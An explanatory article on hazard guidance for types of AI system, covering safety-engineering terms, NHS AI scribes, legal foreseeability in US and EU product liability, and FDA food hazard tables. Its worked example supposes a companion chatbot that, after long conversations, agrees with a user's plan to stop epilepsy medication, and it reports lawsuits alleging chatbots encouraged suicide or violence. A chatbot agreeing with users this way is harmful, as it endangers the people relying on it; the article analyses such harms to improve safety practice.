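# Foreseeable-harm guidance and hazard analysis for types of AI system

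## Hazards, harms and guidance for a type of system

Hazard guidance is a published document that sets out the foreseeable harms of one type of product, the hazards that cause them and the measures that control them. A public authority or standards body writes it once, and every maker of that product type can start its own safety analysis from it. Food manufacturers in the United States, for instance, can start from the regulator's tables of hazards by food category. A public body could do the same for types of AI system, such as coding agents, note-taking tools that doctors use, or companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and meet social or emotional needs over time. This is still mostly a proposal for AI, though one part of the English health service has tried something close to it.

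The vocabulary is older than the AI systems, and most of it comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. ISO and IEC are international federations of national standards bodies.

### From hazard to harm

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the near-boiling water or mains current in an electric kettle. The water hurts nobody while the kitchen is empty. A *hazardous situation* begins when circumstances expose people, property or the environment to the hazard. For example, a toddler walks in while the kettle's cord is hanging over the edge of the worktop. If the child pulls the cord and the kettle tips over, ISO/IEC calls that a *hazardous event*, and the resulting scald is the *harm*.

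*Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm once that event occurs. A toddler is unlikely to avoid the harm, because the water arrives in an instant and a two-year-old does not know to jump back. *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), an introduction from the engineering consultancy Warren Forensics, gives the example of a chain saw, which poses different risks to a tree surgeon and to someone who sculpts wood with it. A risk estimate therefore has to take into account the user and the setting as well as the product.

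A *control* is a measure that removes a hazard or reduces its risk, such as a shorter cord. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after controls are in place. A kettle always has some, because it has to boil water. ISO/IEC therefore define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they advise drafters to avoid the word "safe" where it adds nothing, because the public tends to read it as a promise of no risk. They also warn that a control for one risk can create another. For example, if the cord is very short, people may run an extension lead past the sink.

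ISO/IEC's definition of harm covers people's health, property and the environment. AI systems can also wrong people without damaging any of these. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, gives the example of an AI system that denies someone a loan on discriminatory grounds. A definition of harm for AI therefore has to include damage to people's rights.

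### The order of risk reduction

ISO/IEC rank controls by how dependable they are, with safer design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A safer design is likely to keep working, but guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. For the kettle, the designer would first shorten the cord and widen the base, then add a locking lid that keeps most of the water in if the kettle falls. The last step would be a warning to keep the kettle away from children, which the designer could not use in place of the other measures.

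The same order applies to software. The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, covers hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements produced by language models. The MHRA wants makers of health AI to reduce the risks from hallucinations "primarily through safety by design".

AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note or letter. The health service also calls them ambient voice technology. A maker could leave out any function that suggests a diagnosis, which is a design measure. It could build the software so that no note enters the patient's record until a clinician has approved it, which is a protective measure. Or it could tell clinicians to check every note. In *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England asks health organisations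 to make sure that users review and approve outputs before anything further happens, and lists over-reliance by users among the risks. A check that depends on a tired doctor reading carefully ranks near the bottom of the order of measures, even if the software requires the doctor to click to approve the note.

### Taxonomy, process, analysis and guidance

The developer of a new AI scribe would learn different things from a list of AI harms, a risk-management standard and hazard guidance. People sometimes offer a list or a standard as a substitute for hazard guidance.

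A taxonomy of AI harms sorts the kinds of harm that AI causes, usually across all its applications. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) has nine main categories and 69 sub-categories. It draws on earlier taxonomies and a repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, and is meant for journalists, campaigners and the general public as well as product teams. CSET's framework instead breaks each harm into four components: the AI system, the affected entity, the harm itself and the link between the system and the harm. The scribe's developer could use it to record a case in which the affected entity is a patient, the harm is a wrong prescription and the link is an allergy missing from the note, but only if someone had already thought of the missing allergy. A taxonomy is useful for checking that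 an analysis has not overlooked a whole kind of harm, but its list is the same for a scribe as for facial recognition software.

A general risk-management process lays down the steps and leaves the content to whoever follows them. In ISO/IEC's version the maker

1. identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and others whom the product affects;
2. identifies the intended use and assesses the misuse that it can reasonably foresee;
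3. identifies the hazards at every stage of the product's life;
4. estimates and evaluates the risk from each hazard;
5. reduces any risk that is not tolerable, and repeats the assessment until it is.

The draft European standard prEN 18228 sets out a process of this kind for AI. England already has two such standards for health software. Roche explains in *Digital Clinical Safety and AVT*, a talk for general practices, that organisations that make the software must follow DCB0129 and those that use it must follow DCB0160. DCB0129 requires the scribe's developer to assess the clinical risks and write a safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe enough to use. Both standards cover every digital health technology that could harm patients, so they do not describe the particular ways in which scribes go wrong.

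A hazard analysis is a structured search for the hazards of one system, how they lead to harm and what would control them. Engineers have several methods for this, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control and interactions as well as broken parts. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who work on complex systems or teach hazard analysis, and heard of teams tracking their hazards in spreadsheets.

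TORTUS, which makes a scribe, has described some of the work behind such an analysis. Clinicians labelled the errors in a language model's output, the team compared the effects of different prompts, models and workflows, and a safety analysis followed. Omissions were more common than hallucinations. This is the company's own account, and its worked example used GPT-4 as it stood in early 2024, so the error rates are out of date. They also would not apply to a rival's product with a different model and prompts. According to HTN's *investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026), NHS England's registry listed 19 suppliers of scribes by August 2026, each with its own product to analyse.

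Software makes it harder to say which step in the chain leading to harm is the hazard. Suppose a patient wonders aloud whether she has a heart problem, the scribe records heart disease, and another doctor later prescribes for it. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, a medical-device consultancy's article on common mistakes, objects to calling such wrong information a hazard, because it harms no one directly and is only one element in a chain of causes. But the article also accepts a definition under which a hazard is any outward behaviour or failure of a device that contributes to harm. The false entry would qualify under that definition, and NHS England counts incorrect information among its "clinical hazards". Either usage can work, but whoever writes hazard guidance has to choose one, or some makers will list as hazards what others list as causes.

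Hazard guidance is published for a whole type of system and contains what such analyses have in common. Its simplest form is a hazard list, a table of the hazards to consider. A fuller form is a sample hazard analysis for a generic member of the type, which makers then adapt. ISO/IEC advise drafters of product standards to consider including a list of the known hazards, perhaps as an annex. They also want drafters to decide who assesses the risks. The committee can do this for specific hazards it already knows, or makers can do it for the hazards they identify themselves.

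NHS England's document on scribes is partly guidance in this sense. The hazards it lists include notes that lack critical information, get the context wrong or arrive late. A scribe may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, or perform poorly with some accents and speech disorders, and a user's free-text instructions may lead it to produce output outside its intended purpose. A developer who read this before starting would know a good deal about what to test. But NHS England wrote the document for organisations that adopt scribes, and it mostly lists hazards and controls separately, without tracing each hazard to a harm. NHS England has also promised example hazard logs, at first for early 2026. In May 2026, its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* still listed them as planned for 2026 and 2027.

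The health service in South West England has gone further. Wessex LMCs' *System-level and pilot approach to clinical risk management for primary care* describes a scheme for general practices that want to pilot a scribe. The regional programme gives practices a log of known hazards. They record any others they find during the pilot on a separate template and agree to report their findings back to help later pilots. Roche, the programme's clinical safety officer, calls the work "supplier agnostic", meaning that it covers scribes in general. He attributes the approach to a lack of local expertise, a shortage of safety officers and the duplication of effort between practices. A practice that uses another's findings is still responsible for any harm that results. The scheme is for users of scribes, not developers, but developers could work from a shared log in much the same way.

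The present lists should not be assumed complete. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, found in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* that adoption was accelerating while the safety implications were "not fully understood", and that routes for reporting AI-related incidents were still immature. HSSIB expects to publish its investigation in summer 2027. Until then, a low number of reported injuries would be weak evidence of safety because, as ISO/IEC point out, few recorded accidents do not necessarily mean a low risk.

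### "Hazard" in AI incident reporting

People who track AI incidents use the word "hazard" differently. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) contains the definitions that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, now uses. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human and other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", even if no harm has occurred.

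The OECD therefore counts near misses as hazards, such as when a scribe drops a penicillin allergy from a note and a pharmacist notices in time. A safety engineer would call that episode a hazardous event and say the hazard was the scribe's existing tendency to leave things out. The two senses overlap a little, because Perset and Aranda also count elements of a system's design, training and operating context as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead classes near misses as incidents, and its authors knew of no consensus definition as of July 2025.

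The difference matters when looking for the hazards of a type of AI system, because hazard guidance uses the engineers' sense of the word. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort through news coverage and classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. A developer who searches the monitor for hazards will find news stories. They are useful raw material for a hazard list, but someone still has to work out from each story what the source of harm was and whether other systems of the type share it.

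### The case for hazard guidance in outline

The argument for writing such guidance for AI has four premises.

1. AI systems of one type share hazards, whoever builds them. *What counts as a type of AI system* tests this premise.
2. Many AI developers lack training in safety engineering, so they are likely to miss hazards that a specialist would look for. The evidence on that is in *How developers would use hazard guidance*.
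3. When each developer has to discover the same hazards afresh, the work costs time, and people get hurt before it is done. *What the evidence supports* weighs how much of this cost guidance could save.
4. Makers can reuse published knowledge of hazards in their own analyses. Other industries have tried this for decades, and their record is the subject of *Hazard lists by product type: food and machinery* and *Sample analyses and risk tables for medical devices*.

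The argument depends more on the premise that systems of one type share hazards than on its premise about developers' training. If the systems did not share hazards, there would be nothing worth publishing, whereas guidance could still save developers work even if they were better trained than the argument assumes.

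## When a harm counts as foreseeable

Hazard guidance sets out foreseeable harms, so whoever writes it must decide which harms qualify. Courts make much the same decision after an injury and may consult the guidance. "Foreseeable" has at least three meanings, and a harm can be foreseeable in one sense but not another.

### Foreseen, expected and discoverable harms

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot that gives sensible answers about medicines in short conversations. After several hundred messages, it tends to agree with whatever the user proposes. A woman with epilepsy says she wants to stop taking her tablets, the chatbot encourages her, and she has a seizure.

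The company *actually foresaw* the harm if, for example, one of its engineers had written a memo about long conversations. Even without a memo, perhaps *a competent developer would have foreseen* it, because researchers had published work on chatbots that agree too readily. Even if nobody had published anything, *reasonable testing could have found it*. A few days of long simulated conversations might have been enough.

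The law uses each of these meanings. In Florida, a company is liable for aiding and abetting another's wrong only if it actually knew of the wrong. In an ordinary negligence claim, it is enough that the company should have known. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a maker can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, so the test is what people could have found out.

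Courts do not always distinguish between the meanings. Minnesota's supreme court wrote in 1984 that strict liability for a design treats the maker as knowing the product's risks, whether or not it did. The committee that drafts the state's model jury instructions doubted the court meant to include dangers nobody could have discovered, as Steenson explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (1998).

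### Foreseeable misuse in the EU and foreseeable risk in the US

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that sifts job applications or scores people's credit, has to assess the risks of both the intended use and such misuse, then reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

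The definition repeats the words "reasonably foreseeable", so it does not settle how much odd behaviour a provider has to anticipate. The Act also sets no numerical limit on acceptable harm to people's rights. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that much of this judgement falls to developers, standards bodies and regulators. He puts chatbots in a lower tier, where the provider's duty is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The maker of the chatbot in the example might therefore have no duty under the Act to consider misuse. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the duties for standalone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

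Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The nearest thing to a common text is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(b), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a product is defective in design if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks of harm and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe.

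The AI Act's phrase describes uses, while the Restatement's describes risks, and a use can be easy to foresee when its risk is not. It was easy to predict that lonely people would talk to a companion chatbot for hours, but harder to predict how a chatbot that always agrees would affect them. The AI Act addresses such risks separately by requiring providers of high-risk systems to identify the foreseeable risks of intended use. Providers apply the European test before anyone has suffered harm, whereas American courts apply section 2(b) afterwards, when hindsight makes most accidents look predictable.

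According to Steenson, the Restatement's drafters expected few disputes about foreseeability for mechanical products, because experts generally know what injuries can follow from a foreseeable use. They expected more difficulty with drugs, medical devices and toxic chemicals, since a risk may be unforeseeable when the product goes on sale. For these products, the claimant therefore has to prove that the "relevant community" knew of the risk or should have known. Chatbots resemble drugs in this respect, because nobody can predict their side effects from the design. But a chatbot's developer can run a million simulated conversations without injuring anyone, which a drug company cannot do with patients. It seems fair to expect the developer to find out more about the risks before release.

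Some states still use an older test than Section 2(b), under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Clune found in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024) that about half the states have dropped or restricted the older test. In the others, a claimant may be able to rely on what users expected. American food law uses its own phrase, "known or reasonably foreseeable hazard", which *Hazard lists by product type: food and machinery* explains.

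### Product liability for AI so far

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had supplied the company with technology and computing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. Judges take the claimant's allegations as true at that stage, so the judge made no finding about what either company had foreseen.

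The duty of care still depended largely on foreseeability. The mother first argued that the company owed her son this duty because it controlled a chatbot aimed at minors, but the judge found no authority for that. In Florida, a duty also arises when an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant is in a position to control the risk. The complaint contained many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers, and the judge held that releasing the app to the public had created such a risk. The claim that Google had aided and abetted the company required Google to have actual knowledge. The mother relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of an earlier model, and the judge accepted that these could support an inference of that knowledge.

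The judge also treated Character.AI as a product, but only for claims that arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Hazard guidance would therefore fit American product law better if it described hazards as design features ("the app does not check ages") rather than as content ("the chatbot discusses suicide").

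Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, compares the ruling with earlier litigation over social media addiction, in which courts also judged software by its function and design. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, is more sceptical and suggests that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide the question, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October.

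In a case over a fatal crash, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and should have corrected the mistake made by its Autopilot software. The jury was not persuaded. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) cites the case as an example of a common defence, in which the developer argues that the person using the AI should have prevented the harm.

More rulings are likely. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought new cases against OpenAI within a week in October 2026. Congress has not settled the matter by statute. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a federal duty of care requiring chatbot companies to prevent and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable harms to minors". No federal law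 specifically requires them to test for such harms. California's Adam's Law is covered under *What guidance for companion chatbots would contain*.

EU Directive 2024/2853 imposes liability without fault for defective products, including software, so a claimant has to prove damage, a defect and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by that date. Foreseeability still matters because courts have to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it was defective. It also matters in the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered.

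The directive does not cover every harm that hazard guidance for AI might list. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive would generally not cover a discriminatory loan refusal either. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir interviews a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist groups were divided in late October over whether to bring such rules back.

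### Secrets, deliberate misuse and untested behaviour

If the company in the epilepsy example wrote the memo and kept it secret, the harm was foreseeable for that company. For a rival that never saw the memo, the harm was foreseeable only if published research or reasonable testing would have revealed it. The company that looked for the problem may therefore be in a worse legal position than the one that did not. Rane calls this kind of situation a paradox, because the developers who could foresee harmful behaviour have the least incentive to try. Courts can hold that failing to look is itself negligent, but outsiders will often struggle to prove what a search would have found. If a public body learned of the problem and published it, the rival would find it harder to plead ignorance.

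Deliberate misuse raises a different difficulty, because "foreseeable" can refer to what users in general will do or to what one user will do. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the case should go ahead, and free speech had become part of the dispute (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

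Any developer of a general chatbot can predict that a few of its many users will ask for help with violence, and that is reason enough to test how the chatbot responds. OpenAI may well be right that it could not have predicted this man's plans, which matters if the claim is that it should have warned someone about him. Hazard guidance can only use general predictions, because it describes a type of system rather than individual users.

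Older product cases suggest that courts will not excuse a maker merely because someone misused the product. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer’s Design Process* describes a case against the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand in which the court found the misuse reasonably foreseeable and held that the company had not done enough about the risk. A manager had testified that testing additional safety features would be a "complete waste of time".

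Testing can reveal a harmful behaviour that nobody predicted. Rane gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The car's software had not learned to deal with jaywalkers. Its programmers may not have known that, because such systems learn from data and nobody writes out what they have learned. But everyone knows that people jaywalk, and putting a dummy in the middle of the road would have been an obvious test. The harm was discoverable because the circumstances were ordinary, even if the car's response to them was a surprise.

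*Avoiding product liability claims* reports that American courts have long examined how much testing a maker did, and that the easiest cases for them are those with little or none. In other cases, what counts as reasonable testing depends on the facts. One objection is that, after an accident, an expert can always devise a test that would have caught the problem. No developer can try every message a chatbot might receive. A fair standard therefore needs a way to identify in advance which tests a developer should run, and the known hazards of that type of system are a sensible place to start.

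### Rare harms at scale

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kind of chatbot causes one serious injury in every 10 million conversations. A service with 1,000 conversations a day would cause, on average, one serious injury about every 27 years. A service with 100 million conversations a day would cause about ten a day.

The operator of the large service cannot say who will be injured next, but it can predict the number of injuries quite well. The small operator will probably go out of business before it sees an injury. If there were 1,000 small operators of that size, they would together handle a million conversations a day, and one of their users would be injured about every ten days. No single operator would see a pattern, but a public body that collected reports from all of them might see it within months. This is a good reason to gather knowledge of hazards by type of system.

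Random testing would not help the small operator much. If *p* is the chance of an injury in one conversation, the chance of seeing at least one injury in *n* test conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 10 million, 100,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. The operator would need about 30 million for a 95% chance.

A tester who knows where to look needs far fewer tests. Suppose the injuries happen only when users talk about stopping a medicine, and one conversation in 1,000 covers that topic. The injury rate among those conversations is then one in 10,000, so 30,000 targeted tests would give the same 95% chance. A small company could afford to simulate that many. So whether reasonable testing could have found a rare harm depends heavily on what the tester already suspected. A published hazard list would give every developer the same grounds for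 suspicion.

Scale also affects what a developer should do about a foreseen harm. The risk per conversation is the same in both services, but if a fix costs £1 million once, the small operator would pay that to prevent one injury in 27 years and the large one to prevent about 3,650 a year. Section 2(b) involves weighing risks against the costs of a safer design, so the large operator would find it much harder to defend leaving the fix out.

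### Whether publishing a hazard makes the harm foreseeable in law

A public body's listing of a hazard would make any harm from it foreseeable in law only if several other things were also true.

To show that a harm was foreseeable, the guidance would have to describe it in enough detail. Courts do not usually require that anyone foresaw the exact events, and the judge in *Garcia* accepted a general risk to users. Still, if a user had a seizure after stopping a medicine, the warning "In long conversations, the chatbot may agree with a user's plan to stop taking a medicine" would be much stronger evidence than "Chatbots may harm wellbeing".

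The guidance would also have to come out before the product is sold. Under the Restatement, courts judge a product as it was at the time of sale, so a hazard report published in June is weak evidence of what a developer should have known when it sold the product in March, unless the report draws on research that was already public. Developers update chatbots so often that courts may have to decide which version counts as the one the user received.

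The developer would also have to be someone who ought to have read the official guidance. Under Minnesota's model jury instructions, which Steenson quotes, a manufacturer has to keep up with scientific knowledge in its field. A company that sells a companion chatbot could hardly claim that official guidance on companion chatbots was outside its field. The maker of a general-purpose model would have a stronger basis for that claim if its customers had turned the model into a companion without telling the maker.

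The court would have to give the listing some weight, too. A cautious authority might list hazards that nobody has seen cause harm. The listing would then prove that someone had thought of the hazard, but the developer could still argue that the risk looked too remote to act on. Guidance would be more useful to courts and developers if it gave the evidence for each hazard.

Foreseeability is only one part of a claim. The woman with epilepsy would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to her seizure and, under section 2(b), that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Guidance that listed workable controls could also help her show that such a design was available.

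Publication gives a claimant a document showing what the relevant community knew, but it does not by itself make a harm foreseeable in law. The document matters most when there is no internal memo showing that the developer knew of the risk. If there is such a memo, publication would add little to the case against the developer.

### Following accepted practice as a defence

Developers could use the same document in their defence. A company could show that it had considered every listed hazard, adopted the recommended controls and tested the result. Or it could point out that the harm was not on the list and argue that nobody expected it.

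Evidence of industry practice helps but seldom decides a case. Under the Restatement, as Steenson explains, a court may hear such evidence, but a jury may still find a product defective even if no manufacturer had adopted the safer design. A whole industry can be careless, and if custom were a complete defence, the companies with the most to lose from a higher standard would set the standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats were caught in a storm without working radios, which would have brought weather warnings. An American appeals court held the owners responsible for not providing radios, although few owners did.

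Safety regulations get more weight than custom. Under section 4 of the Restatement, a product that breaks an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses, but a product that complies may still be defective. Most hazard guidance would be voluntary and so would not count as a regulation. A developer would not automatically be liable for ignoring it or protected by following it.

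The drafters allowed that compliance with a regulation might sometimes be conclusive, if the regulation is recent and deals with the very issue in dispute, and the court is confident that the process behind it was thorough and drew on real expertise. Compliance deserves little or no weight if someone gave the regulator false information or withheld what it needed. AI guidance would be hard to keep recent enough, because the systems change within months. A company that hid its memo from the authority could not expect much benefit from following guidance that the memo would have changed. In the EU, following a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but that presumption covers regulatory duties and does not settle a claim for compensation.

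### Rane's questions for courts

Rane proposes that courts start from two presumptions about AI, which developers could rebut with evidence. The first is that AI systems behave differently from people and less predictably, so a car company could not simply assume that a pedestrian should have anticipated the car's mistake. The second is that AI should not make decisions where there is a significant possibility of harm to people.

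To rebut them, a developer could publish detailed analyses of how its system behaves and fails. It could also have independent testers try the system on a representative sample of real uses, let outsiders verify the data and code, and review the system again before anyone put it to a new use. When a case reached court, the judge would ask questions such as these:

- Did anyone test the model for pitfalls that AI researchers already know about, such as racial or gender bias?
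- Did the tests cover a representative sample of real uses, and can an outsider confirm that?
- Did anyone suppress or remove bad results?
- Who provided the test data, and can third parties obtain it?
- Could unpredictable behaviour in this use lead to serious harm?
- Can a person override the system?

This is an academic proposal and does not bind any court. Its main advantage is that a judge could answer most of the questions from records of what the developer did, without working out what its engineers were thinking. It would also reward developers for testing their systems, whereas current law can reward them for not knowing the risks.

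The proposal has weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic release safety reports with their major models, so Rane overstates the secrecy when he writes that the makers of the main closed systems publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. The presumption against AI in harmful decisions is very broad and could count against a medical system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors. A representative sample would also miss many rare harms, so a developer could answer every question honestly without ever having seen the problem.

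Hazard guidance could partly make up for this. A court can answer Rane's question about known pitfalls only if it can find out what they are, and at present the two sides' experts would have to argue over that. If there were guidance for companion chatbots, the judge in the epilepsy case could check whether it listed long conversations about medicines as a hazard, and then ask the company for its test results.

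## Hazard lists by product type: food and machinery

American law requires most food factories to write a hazard analysis for each type of food they make. The analysis must cover every "known or reasonably foreseeable hazard", and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has drafted tables to help factories identify these hazards. The tables form Appendix 1 of FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Risk-Based Preventive Controls for Human Food*, non-binding guidance that first came out in 2016. FDA issued a revised draft of the appendix in January 2024.

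Machinery makers have an older system, in which a committee writes a safety standard for one kind of machine, such as an industrial robot. The standard lists the hazards and what to do about each one.

### Three tiers of food hazard

The food regulation sorts hazards into three tiers, each narrower than the one before.

1. A *hazard* is any biological, chemical or physical agent that could cause illness or injury.
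2. A *known or reasonably foreseeable hazard* is one that is known to be, or has the potential to be, associated with the factory or its food.
3. A *hazard requiring a preventive control* is one that a person who knows how to make food safely would act on, given how severe the harm would be and how probable it is without any controls.

Mercury is a hazard mainly in seafood, so a bakery can usually rule it out immediately. *Salmonella* in raw dough is foreseeable, so the bakery has to evaluate it. Whether the hazard needs a preventive control depends on what the bakery does with the dough and who will eat it.

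Appendix 1 covers only the middle tier. FDA leaves it to each factory to decide which of the foreseeable hazards need a control.

### How FDA compiled the tables

The appendix divides food into 16 groups, including bakery items, dairy, fruits and vegetables, snack foods, and spices and herbs. Each group has categories and subcategories, often with storage conditions. Comments clarify some borderline cases, such as biscotti, which count as cookies.

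Each subcategory has a row, and an X in a column marks a hazard that the factory should evaluate. The biological hazard tables have 11 columns, for hazards such as *Salmonella*, parasites and viruses. Most of the chemical hazard tables have six, for drug residues, arsenic, cadmium, lead, natural toxins and pesticides.

FDA's food scientists worked on the rows with experts whom a contractor recruited from industry and universities. They used scientific publications, recall notices, results of pesticide monitoring, and material from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. FDA's scientists could also consult unpublished databases, including the one for reports to the agency's Reportable Food Registry, so a single manufacturer could not have assembled all of this information.

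The experts began with 12 major causes of foodborne illness in the United States. FDA later removed one of them, the bacterium *Shigella*, because measures against *Salmonella* or harmful *E. coli* would generally control it too. For the same reason, the row for raw cocoa beans has an X only for *Salmonella*, although other dangerous bacteria can be present.

FDA left allergens out of the tables for a different reason. An undeclared allergen could turn up in most foods, so nearly every row would have had an X. Factories still have to consider allergens, which another chapter covers.

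### From a table row to a factory's decision

Suppose a factory makes chilled bowls of cooked quinoa and chopped vegetables. Quinoa is in the whole grains subcategory, whose row has five marks. One is for *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium whose spores can survive cooking. A footnote limits this mark to grain that becomes wet enough for the bacterium to grow. The cooked quinoa is wet enough, so the factory has to evaluate the hazard.

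In FDA's chapter on conducting a hazard analysis, the factory considers how serious an illness from the hazard could be, how long it might last and whether the likely customers are especially vulnerable, such as infants or hospital patients. It then estimates how likely the hazard is without a preventive control, using data on outbreaks and recalls, scientific papers and its own test results.

FDA offers a six-column worksheet for recording the answers. The quinoa factory might fill it in like this:

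| Ingredient or step | Potential hazard | Preventive control needed? | Reason | Control | Applied at this step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving dry quinoa | *B. cereus* spores | Yes | Spores can survive cooking and grow in wet grain | Rapid cooling | No |
| Cooking | *Salmonella* survives | Yes | Undercooked grain could make people ill | Minimum time and temperature | Yes |
| Cooling | *B. cereus* grows | Yes | Grain that cools slowly gives spores time to germinate | Rapid cooling | Yes |
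| Chopping vegetables | Metal fragments | Yes | A blade can break | Metal detector after packing | No |

The metal fragments are not in the tables of Appendix 1. The factory has to find that hazard by looking at its own equipment.

A company that sells dry quinoa in bags would use the same row but reach different conclusions. It does not need to consider *B. cereus*, because the grain stays dry until the customer cooks it. It must consider *Salmonella*, but could decide against a preventive control if the label gives adequate cooking instructions and customers are likely to follow them. FDA points out that people make dips from dry soup mixes without cooking them, so a cooking instruction is not always enough.

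The worksheet also asks for the reason behind each "No". FDA suggests listing some hazards that clearly need no control and explaining why, especially if people have argued about them. An inspector can then see that the factory considered these hazards.

Sometimes the way a food is made removes the hazard for the whole subcategory. Caramel makers boil sugar, butter and condensed milk for several minutes at up to about 116°C, which kills bacteria such as *Listeria*. Chewy caramel can't be made without this step, so the experts left the row for caramels and similar sweets blank. They couldn't leave the row for soups and sauces blank, because only some recipes involve such harsh treatment.

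### Why FDA removed the process tables

The 2016 draft had a third set of tables, for hazards that come from the manufacturing process. FDA dropped them in 2024 because such hazards are generally unique to each factory. For example, if one company bottles a drink in glass and another bottles it in plastic, only the first has to worry about broken glass. Neither an X nor a blank for glass in that drink's row would be right for both companies.

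Some of the old entries were also hard to explain. The first draft listed undeclared allergens as a process hazard for ready-to-drink flavoured tea but not for several other drinks, including juice-based ones, according to O'Connell and DeBode (2024) in *Revisions to Appendix 1*, a memo for an alliance of food industry groups.

FDA has replaced the tables with descriptions of common process hazards and examples, such as a cooling system that fails or the wrong label on the production line. Each factory is supposed to work out which hazards apply to it. This is probably more accurate than the tables were, but it gives less help to a small company that has never analysed a production line before. FDA has not updated the chapter on hazard analysis to match, and it still refers to tables of process-related hazards in Appendix 1.

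The 2024 draft also emphasizes ingredients more than finished foods, since manufacturers can vary a recipe in many ways. It has no chemical hazard table for bakeries, so a bakery looks up its flour, eggs, fruit and chocolate separately. The table of biological hazards for fruits and vegetables used to have 14 categories, and O'Connell and DeBode count four in the new version.

### Disputes over what belongs on the list

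Besides its concerns about the science, the industry alliance (the Food and Beverage Issue Alliance) complained in 2022 about how FDA used the first draft during inspections. It wanted FDA to train inspectors to treat the appendix as a resource for companies, "not a checklist". If inspectors did have a checklist, the alliance wanted FDA to publish it separately.

FDA only partly met the request. In the new introduction, it explains that the tables are meant to help companies and that a marked hazard may not apply to every product in a subcategory, but it does not tell inspectors to stop using the tables as a checklist. Such use can make guidance binding in practice, because a company may find it easier to add a hazard to its plan than to argue with an inspector.

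Companies also disputed particular marks. The alliance asked why *B. cereus* was a hazard for corn, and FDA kept a mark for cornmeal and corn flour without explaining why. Fresh produce companies objected to marking *Clostridium botulinum*, which causes botulism, as a hazard for all fresh-cut vegetables, because producers handle different vegetables in very different ways. FDA kept that mark too, although it says in a footnote to the table that it knows of no reports of botulism from commercial fresh-cut leafy greens in low-oxygen packaging.

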